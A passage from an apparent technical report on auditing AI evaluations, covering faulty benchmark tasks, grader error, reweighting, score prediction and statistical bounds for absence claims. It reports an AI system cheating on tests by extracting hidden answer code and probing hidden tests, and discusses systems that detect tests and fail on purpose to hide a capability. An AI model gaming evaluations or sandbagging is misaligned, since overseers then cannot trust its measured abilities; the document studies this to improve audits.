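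Software benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, while others checked for features that the description didn't include. OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 system didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of all 500. A system that failed those 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, not far above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

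Systems may pass a faulty task for the wrong reason. All the frontier systems OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which the model had learned about from the software's release notes.

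OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person who audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

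The best systems already passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, these systems must pass some of the broken ones. One explanation is that some tests cover too little and accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The faults therefore both raise and lower scores, so simply removing 30% of the tasks from the denominator cannot correct a published score.

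Reviewing only failures would bias an audit. Suppose the auditor re-examines the 136 failed attempts in the running example and finds that a fifth of them were correct solutions that bad tests had rejected. Counting these as passes raises the score from 83% to 86.4%. She hasn't checked the 664 passes for incomplete solutions, so her review could only raise the score. She should review random samples of both passes and failures, and decide which faults disqualify a task before she sees how the system did on it.

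### Using response patterns to find bad questions

Large benchmarks have too many questions for experts to check them all. If strong systems get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be at fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this idea into a test, using the results of 114 systems on seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. Their model adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the two-parameter curve:

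P(matching the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They fit the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that stronger systems match the answer key more often, and once with the ceiling fixed at 0, so that stronger systems match the key less often. They flag the question if the second curve fits better. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest systems disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%.

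Both percentages come from comparing the labels with AI judgments, which GPT-5.4 combined from several strong systems to decide which labels were wrong. If those systems share a misconception, they could agree on a wrong answer and cause a correct label to be marked wrong. The method is a good way to choose questions for experts to check, but an auditor shouldn't delete questions based on it alone.

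Results on the flagged questions can also provide evidence about how a system was trained. One reward model, a system trained to score other systems' answers, matched the faulty labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider two explanations, that its training data included benchmark data or that its makers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they can't tell which is right from the answers alone.

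### How to score cheating

A system can also pass a sound test without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy not allowed in the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

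The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure probably understates what the system can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Scoring it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining attempts are representative, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

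In an audit of an average, the choice of how to count cheating has a smaller effect but can still determine the verdict. Suppose 40 of the 664 successes in the running example involved cheating. The observed rate would be 83% if those attempts count as successes, 82.1% if they are excluded, and 78% if they count as failures. The claim that the system "solves" tasks supports counting them as failures, but the auditor and developer should agree on a rule in advance. It is better still to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Undetected cheating would remain in the score, so a hand-marked sample should include successful attempts in full, not just their final answers.

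### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation usually biases a result downwards. A system without a necessary tool, or with its reasoning switched off, will fail tasks it could otherwise solve, and repeating the test under the same conditions won't reveal this. The low score isn't an error if the claim names those conditions, but it is if the claim is about what the system is able to do, as OpenAI argued when two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

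In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic research for this problem. The figures here come from the September version of the paper, which was first published in May 2026. From 112,303 search results, they identified 18,574 papers that evaluate AI systems in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. Among full-text papers on systems with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. About half of all abstracts nevertheless stated conclusions about AI in general.

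The median paper tested a system 10.45 points below the best one available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't report their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to infer them. In the 746 scored papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

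That gap measures which systems researchers tested, not how well they elicited them. Testing an old system isn't a measurement error unless someone applies the result to newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply losses from elicitation to show how they could compound. If each of nine choices preserves 95% of a system's performance, together they preserve 63%, and at 90% each they preserve 39%. Real losses don't simply multiply, because one improvement can make up for the lack of another. The audit didn't rerun any evaluations, so it can't show how many published failures would have become successes.

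An auditor can't measure elicitation error the way she can measure grader error with a hand-marked sample, because nobody can observe how a system would have done under the best possible elicitation. She can try several harnesses and budgets, including one proposed by the developer, but she should choose between them using tasks outside her random sample. If she tried ten on the sample itself and reported the highest score, she would be selecting partly for luck, which would bias the score upwards.

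### What each approach can do about a faulty grader

Choosing the 200 tasks at random makes them representative of the pool but does not correct the grader's bias. With the lenient grader, a larger sample would give a narrower interval around 83%, although the true rate is 76.8%. Random sampling does help with marking by hand, because a small set of attempts chosen at random is representative of all the attempts.

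An explicit model can include sensitivity and specificity as parameters, but marks from a single grader don't identify them. An observed rate of 83% is consistent with a perfect grader and a true rate of 83%, the lenient grader and a true rate of 76.8%, or the strict grader and a true rate of 92%. More attempts can't distinguish these cases. An analyst has to add hand marks, assume that several graders err independently, or state a prior for the error rates. The influence of such a prior doesn't fade as the sample grows, so an analyst who relies on one should report how the verdict changes under other plausible priors.

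A predictor trained on a lenient grader's marks reproduces the grader's mistakes, and a held-out test marked by the same grader won't reveal them. The forecasts may average 83% and match the recorded success rate in every bin. If the grader is especially lenient on certain topics, the predictor can learn that too, which improves its apparent accuracy. To detect the problem, the auditor has to compare the forecasts with hand marks. If she expects the forecasts to average 6 points above the hand-marked success rate, that gap would be only about two standard errors on 200 tasks, so she might need to mark several hundred to be confident that it was real.

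## Extending a result to other tasks, settings and later systems

People often read a verdict more broadly than the auditor wrote it. If she finds that a system solves at least 80% of 5,000 bug reports, customers who have different bugs or who buy the next version will expect a similar result. Random sampling alone doesn't justify either expectation. To extend the result, the auditor needs to know how the new tasks relate to the old ones, or how the new system relates to earlier systems.

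### One sample for several settings

Suppose the auditor wants the success rate in each of m settings, such as m customers with different mixes of work. A separate sample for every customer would be wasteful if many of their tasks are alike. Wu and colleagues prove that with a suitable shared sample, the number of tests needed grows no faster than:

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the largest error the auditor will accept in any of the m estimates, and δ is the risk she will accept that at least one of them is further off. V measures how well a single sampling plan can cover all the settings. If the plan draws a task with probability q, and the task turns up in a given setting with probability p, the mismatch between the plan and that setting is:

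mismatch = average of (p/q − 1)² over tasks drawn from the plan

Each plan has a setting that it matches worst. V is the smallest value that the mismatch in that setting can take across all plans.

If all m settings are identical, the plan can match them, so p/q is always 1, V is 0, and the number of settings affects the number of tests needed only through the logarithm. If the settings have no tasks in common, the best plan gives each setting 1/m of the tests. For any one setting, p/q is then m on its own tasks and 0 on all others, so 1 + V equals m, and the auditor needs about as many tests as for m separate audits. Wu and colleagues show that no other method can avoid this growth in general, even if the auditor only wants the success rate in the worst setting.

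Most cases fall in between. Suppose one customer's work is 80% Python and 20% Fortran, and another's is the reverse. If half the tests are in each language, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and 1 + V is 1.36. Apart from the logarithm, the shared sample needs 36% more tests than a sample for one customer, while two separate samples need 100% more.

The formula describes how the number of tests grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. In the proof, the auditor divides her sample into blocks, averages the results in each, and reports the median of these averages. For an error of 3 points, each block would contain about 8,900 tasks even if V were 0. In practice, an ordinary weighted average would need far fewer.

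The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows how common every task is in every setting. She can relax this assumption a little, because if a new setting differs from a listed one in at most 2% of its tasks, the two success rates differ by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the system does on those tasks.

### Reweighting results for a different pool

The same weights let an auditor apply old results to a single new pool. She multiplies each result by p/q, which is how common that kind of task is in the new pool relative to the old one. Suppose the pool in the running example is 90% Python tasks and 10% Fortran tasks, and the system succeeds on 88% of Python attempts and 38% of Fortran attempts. Its average is 83%. For a customer whose work is half Fortran, the reweighted estimate is 63%, so the 80% claim would be badly misleading.

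The new estimate is also less precise, because it gives each of the 20 Fortran tasks in the sample a weight of 5 and each of the 180 Python tasks a weight of 0.56. With these weights, the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 72 tasks drawn from the customer's mix.

Reweighting fails for kinds of task missing from the old pool, because there are no results to weight. It also becomes erratic when a kind of task was extremely rare there. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of the customer's work but only one in a million tasks in the old pool. Each such task would get a weight of 10,000, and V would be about 100, even though these tasks can change the average by at most one point. The auditor would do better to leave them out and add a point to her margin of error.

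The auditor may also weight by the wrong features, which is harder to notice. Weighting by language assumes that the customer's Fortran tasks are as hard for the system as the Fortran tasks in the old pool. If the customer's programs are much longer, the estimate will be wrong, and the auditor can't detect this from the old results unless she also recorded length. No set of weights can correct for a new harness or a new version of the system, because these change the results themselves.

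### Predicting a full score from a few tasks

Testing a system on a whole benchmark is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict a new system's full score from its results on a few dozen tasks and the complete results of earlier systems. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 of these methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, with results from at least 84 systems on each benchmark. Each method could use at most 50 tasks per new system.

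In their first experiment, a random three quarters of the systems provided the complete results, and the methods predicted scores for the rest. In the second, the weakest half provided the results and the methods predicted scores for the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Method, with 50 tasks | New systems similar to old | New systems stronger than old |
|---|---|---|
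| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar systems, regression reduced the error by more than a third, and choosing the tasks carefully added little. With stronger systems, regression was far less accurate than the plain average. Testing on 200 tasks instead of 50 lowered the regression's error only to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. The regression was fitted to the relationship between scores on a few tasks and full scores among weak systems, and that relationship did not hold for the stronger ones.

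The item response model performed much better, probably because its curve allows a system's ability to exceed that of every earlier system, whereas the regression has no such structure. This favours explicit models when an auditor has to extrapolate, although the item response model still did no better than a plain average, which requires no assumptions about ability.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is closely related to prediction-powered inference, and forecasts the result on each task from the older systems' results on that task. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new systems were stronger, but its advantage shrank from 12.6% with 50 tasks to 2.3% with 200. In the running example, a 2.3% gain would raise the auditor's lower limit from 0.794 to 0.795, which is still below the claim.

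In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results, the best regression had an average error of 2.7 points with 50 tasks, while the plain average of a random sample had an average error of 3.3 points with 100. This contradicts their statement that a plain random sample beats all the other methods if it gets twice as many tasks, even among similar systems.

### Later replies

Earlier studies mostly tested these methods on random splits of the available systems, according to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), though some held out whole families of systems or split them by release date. The type of split matters a great deal. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose tasks that were informative about the full score but didn't duplicate each other, and used a regression that can also account for pairs of tasks.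 With 10% of the tasks and complete results from 30 systems, their typical error among similar systems was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a random sample of tasks.

Holding out a whole family, such as all of Meta's systems, left the error at 1.9. Training on the weakest half and testing on the strongest 30% raised it to 11.4, compared with 3.8 for a random sample and 3.6 for AIPW. The predicted ranking of the strong systems was also much less accurate than the ranking from a random sample. These methods therefore handle a new developer's system better than a system stronger than all its predecessors, but auditors of frontier systems usually face the second case.

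Later work has improved the methods, but testing for this is still necessary. *BayesAME* (2026) describes a Bayesian extension of AIPW that matched or outperformed the original on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses old results even when earlier systems answered different questions, which makes the training data easier to assemble.

### Scaling laws fitted to earlier systems

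A scaling law can predict a system's performance from the computing power used to train it, as well as from its size. Compute alone is a poor guide across developers, because some get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced it with capabilities that they estimated from published benchmark scores. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variation among 77 open systems. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each target benchmark:

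log-odds of success = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the system's scores on the three components. Within a family of systems, these scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 systems that had used relatively little compute and tested them on 30 that had used more. Forecasts from the curves were much more accurate than forecasts from compute on tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, such as unscrambling words. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September on 20 newer systems, including Llama 3.1-405B, then among the most capable open systems. They reported that the forecasts remained accurate. Their test of forecasts for AI agents was much weaker, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another.

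These curves use a new system's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on another benchmark, so an auditor can't apply them to a system that nobody has tested. They also work best for averages. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a study by Owen in which compute predicted overall performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

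Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a larger test over time, again using training compute. For each level of compute, they estimated a score boundary that 98% of systems should not exceed. They fitted it to open systems from one period and checked it on systems from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of systems at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many new systems exceeded it.

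This test is less demanding than it sounds because the share can't rise above 100%, so a boundary that was far too high would also be off by only 2 points. A second measure, which does penalise such boundaries, was stable on the same four benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. The test also excluded later systems with more compute than any in the earlier period, so the results apply only to later systems within the earlier range of compute.

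A boundary that holds from one quarter to the next can still be badly out of date after a few years. In a separate analysis by size, the estimated limit for systems with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) reports that public capability scores correctly ranked six systems by how much they improved on a set of robot tasks. This supports a claim about ranking, but six systems are too few to predict how much a seventh would improve.

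### Linking old and new versions of a benchmark

Long-term trends also depend on benchmarks that change over time. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems he selected had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed systems released in 2026 had a compute estimate, so outsiders can't test a compute-based scaling law on them.

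To compare two versions of a benchmark, Costa takes the systems that have scores on both and fits a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score

If the slope β is 1, the new version only shifts the scale, and differences between systems stay the same size. For seven systems that METR measured with both its original suite and its enlarged suite of January 2026, β was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling of the horizon on the old suite therefore corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With that slope, a doubling time of 165 days on the old suite would become about 137 days on the new one, close to the 131 that METR reported after the change. Much of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the change of suite.

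The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. For six systems with scores on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, β was 0.98 for log-odds but 1.31 for plain percentages. With so few systems, Costa's comparisons could reliably detect a departure of β from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 systems with scores on both versions, though fewer might be enough if their scores covered a wider range.

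Costa cautions that ordinary regression doesn't fully model errors in both sets of scores. It treats the old scores as exact, so their sampling noise flattens the fitted line, as noise in human task lengths does. If noise made up 5% of the variation in the old horizons, a measured slope of 1.21 would correspond to a true slope of about 1.27. Errors that both versions share, because they have tasks in common, would pull the measured slope towards 1. Both effects suggest that the estimate understates the difference between the two METR suites, but seven systems are too few to confirm this.

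### Tests to make in advance

An auditor who extends a random sample to a new pool assumes that the system's success rate on each kind of task stays the same. She can test this by writing down the reweighted estimate, 63% in the example above, and then drawing a random sample from the new pool to compare with it. With one attempt at each of 100 new tasks, she could clearly detect only a gap of about 15 points or more, partly because the estimate relies on just 20 Fortran tasks. For a single customer, she might as well audit the new pool directly. The test is worth doing when she plans to use the same weights for many customers.

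Anyone who uses an explicit model of task difficulty assumes that each task's difficulty is the same for the new system as for earlier ones. To test this, the auditor can fix the difficulties beforehand, leave out one kind of task, and predict the system's success rate on it from its results on the others. She should set the largest acceptable error before running the omitted tasks. If the prediction is off by more than that, the model doesn't support claims about other untested kinds of task, however well it fits the tested ones.

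An auditor who uses a learned predictor assumes that the new system's results will relate to each other as they did in older systems. A random split of past systems can't test this assumption. She should instead train the predictor on systems released before a certain date, or on the weaker ones, and compare its errors on the rest with those of a random sample. Publishing the forecasts before the next system appears, as Ruan and colleagues did, is even better because nobody can then adjust the method to fit the results.

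A conclusion about one version of a system applies to the next only if the update left performance on these tasks unchanged. To check this, the auditor can keep a private set of tasks and run every version on it. If two versions get different results on 10% of 200 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the change in the average is about 2.2 points. It would be about 3.8 points with a separate random sample of tasks for each version. Repeated use may expose the tasks to the developer, so the auditor should add some new ones each time. If the system improves much more on the old tasks than on the new ones, it has probably trained on the old ones, and the auditor can no longer use them to support a claim about the pool.

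## Claims that a capability is absent

Developers and regulators often need a claim that a system can't do something, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. One success refutes the claim that it can't do so at all, provided somebody checks that the success wasn't a lucky guess or a grading mistake. Failures can't prove the claim, however many there are, because they only support an upper bound on the system's success rate under the conditions of the test.

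### What a run of failures shows

Suppose the auditor draws n tasks at random from a pool and makes one attempt at each. If the system's average success rate over the pool is p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Her 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To conclude that it is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs 2,995 failures in a row.

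If the 300 attempts were 10 at each of 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task nearly always have the same result, she has only about 30 independent observations, and her limit is closer to 9.5%. She should use this higher limit unless she has good evidence that results vary within a task, because a run with no successes is most misleading when attempts at the same task always have the same result.

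*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example of how repeated attempts can cause confusion. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a count of prompts. Readers can work out that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts draw a more harmful response, but not what share of the responses users receive would be harmful.

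A grader that misses real successes also makes the limit too low. If its sensitivity is 90%, the auditor should divide the limit by 0.9, which raises a limit of 1% to about 1.1%.

### Testing against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) uses a one-sided test for claims of absence. The auditor chooses a threshold success rate, such as 1%, and presumes that the system's rate is at least that high. She concludes that it is lower only if a system at the threshold would have less than a 5% chance of producing as few successes as she observed.

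She could not reach that conclusion with 100 attempts, because a system with a success rate of 1% fails all 100 about 37% of the time. She could reach it with 299 attempts, but only if every attempt failed. A system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would succeed at least once in 299 attempts about a quarter of the time, which would prevent her from reaching the conclusion even though it was correct. A plan that allows one success needs 473 attempts and would reach the correct conclusion about such a system 92% of the time.

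Their sequential version lets the auditor stop early. It compares two success rates, say 1% and 0.1%, by multiplying a running score by 0.999/0.99 after each failure and by 0.001/0.01 after each success. Stopping when the score reaches 20 gives an anytime-valid test of the kind described earlier. The score reaches 20 after 332 failures in a row, which is 30% fewer attempts than the 473 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. The saving is limited because any rule that declared absence after fewer than 299 straight failures would wrongly clear a system with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time.

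When an auditor tests several capabilities at once, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test has a 0.5% error rate and needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299. The Simes method is less strict when several results are strong. The auditor needs a correction if she wants to limit the chance of wrongly clearing at least one of the ten, but not if her only claim is that all ten are below the threshold. If that claim is false, at least one capability is above the threshold, and that capability has at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

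Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur's calculations show how this can happen. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that gives a harmful answer to 1% of such prompts would almost always give at least one across all 520, but a system that does so for 0.1% would give none 59% of the time.

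A single harmful answer shows that the system can produce such output, but it can also be evidence for the lower of two possible rates. If the auditor is deciding between rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a system with a 1% rate would typically give about five.

### Checking that the test could have found it

Failures are also little evidence that a capability is absent if the auditor's methods would have missed it anyway, as they may when elicitation is weak. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a positive control, a system already known to have the capability, and recording how often the auditor finds the capability there.

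To interpret a failure to find a capability, an auditor needs to know how often the procedure finds the capability in systems that have it, and how often it reports the capability in systems that don't, which is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a team of experts finds the capability in 90% of campaigns against systems that have it, and reports it in 10% of campaigns against systems that don't. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, that result would be only 1.5 times as likely. The campaign counts as one trial even if the team tries a hundred prompts, because the experts choose each prompt based on the previous answers.

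### Why tests can't certify every case

A claim that a system never fails, or never gives a dangerous answer, covers every possible input. Black-box tests can't certify such claims in general. To prove this, Wu and colleagues treat the system as a function that is right or wrong on each of N inputs, and consider an auditor who uses T queries to estimate the number of wrong answers to within M. If T × (2M + 1) is at most N/4, no strategy gives her a two-thirds chance of success against every system, even if she chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

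The proof compares two systems:

1. One system is always right. The other is wrong on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, which starts at a random place.
2. The block is so small that the auditor's T queries miss it at least three quarters of the time.
3. When they miss it, both systems have given her identical answers, so she has to make the same estimate for both. The true numbers of errors are 0 and 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both.
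4. If she is equally likely to face either system, she is therefore wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than a third.

There are about a million possible addition problems using two whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Even with 262,144 queries, an auditor can't reliably distinguish a perfect adder from one that gets a single problem wrong. The auditor could still estimate the success rate very accurately, because one error barely affects the average.

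Knowing that the system is simple doesn't help the auditor. A program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block, so the theorem holds even when the system is a small logic circuit and the auditor makes more queries than the circuit has parts. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but haven't proved one.

An auditor can draw conclusions about untested cases only with an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an auditor knows that a system computes some parity function. If that function is the wrong one, ten random tests will reveal the error 99.9% of the time. To test a frontier AI system this way, she would need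 a comparable guarantee that its errors can't be rare, and nobody has established one.

### What prior information can buy

Engineers have argued about a similar problem since computers began to control aircraft. American regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could show that a complex program met such a requirement. Their analysis was Bayesian, so the answer depends partly on the assessor's prior beliefs.

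An assessor who has no useful prior beliefs and has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. The same reasoning applies to attempts at tasks. If an auditor considers all success rates equally likely beforehand and then sees 300 attempts all fail, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next 300 will succeed.

Strong prior beliefs allow stronger conclusions, but the tests then add very little. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without failures, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor must already put that chance at 45.8% before the test.

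The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, such as the developer's record. If a method of building software has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12. This is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. An auditor who argues that a system lacks a capability because its predecessors lacked it has the same problem, and developers build new systems to do more than the old ones.

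Later researchers have tried to rely on less prior information. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend a method in which the assessor considers a whole set of possible prior beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion. Suppose the auditor can justify only one statement, that she is 90% sure the success rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The table gives her confidence after a clean run, in the worst case consistent with that statement:

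| Clean attempts | Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 300 | 90% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 99.3% |

In the worst case, the tests never strengthen the original belief, because the true rate could be just above 1 in 10,000. They do make her more confident of the weaker claim. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) relax this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

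Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this tradition to AI and warns against judging reliability by the number of faults. In a classic study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Similarly, a developer who fixes a hundred dangerous prompts may barely change how often users get a dangerous answer.

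Reliability also depends on the user, as Zhao points out, so a clean sample of ordinary customers' requests is weak evidence of how the system will behave for someone trying to misuse it.

### Extrapolating to rare outputs

A prompt that has drawn only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when people send far more prompts than the developer tested:

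1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that it produces the unwanted output.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose that the worst 1% of prompts work at least once in 10,000 tries, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the next two exponents are −2.25 and −1.69. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then work about once in 49 tries, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

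Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores of all the prompts followed a bell curve.

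These results aren't good enough to certify that a rare output is absent. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence, which requires access to the system's output probabilities. Without that access, the auditor has to sample each prompt many times, and if she never sees the unwanted output, she has nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers may change their prompts once they learn what works. The method is more useful as a warning, since a forecast of trouble gives the developer a reason to act before it happens.

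### Systems that behave differently under test

All of these bounds assume that the system behaves during the test as it does in use. If it can recognise a test and responds differently, its results on a random sample of tasks are not a random sample of its behaviour in use.

Running more attempts doesn't help if a system may be hiding a capability. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the system has the capability but fails on purpose whenever it detects a test, and a 95% chance that it lacks the capability. Every attempt will fail in either case, so the probability that it is hiding the capability stays at 5% after 300 failures or 300,000. A positive control doesn't help either if the reference system shows its capability openly. As Kaur notes, the control will then overstate how well the procedure detects the capability in a system that hides it.

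The auditor can make her tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or randomly sample real use after release. Sampling avoids the problem as long as the system can't detect the audit, but it comes too late if a single success would be catastrophic.

### Access to internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the system's parameters and internal activity, and train it further. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about the training data, methods and internal tests.

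The case for giving auditors more than black-box access is particularly strong when the claim is that a capability is absent. With only black-box access, an auditor can't tell whether the system itself refuses a request or a separate filter blocks it. A filter offers no protection if someone steals the system's parameters and runs it without one. Even the system's own refusals may not last, because a small amount of further training on harmful examples can almost entirely undo them. An auditor who does this training can find out whether the refusals were hiding the capability.

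Further training can mislead an auditor by teaching the system something new. To check for this, she can give the same training to a weaker system that she is confident lacks the capability. If that system also starts to succeed, the training may have supplied the capability to both systems.

White-box access makes a search more likely to find a capability that is present, so a search that finds nothing is better evidence of absence, though not proof. Casper and colleagues expect tools that interpret a system's internal workings to give stronger assurances about the knowledge it contains. To quantify that assurance, an auditor would have to measure how often the tools miss capabilities that researchers have deliberately hidden. Developers also worry that white-box access could lead to leaks, and one compromise is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the system without being able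 to copy its parameters.

### What absence claims cost

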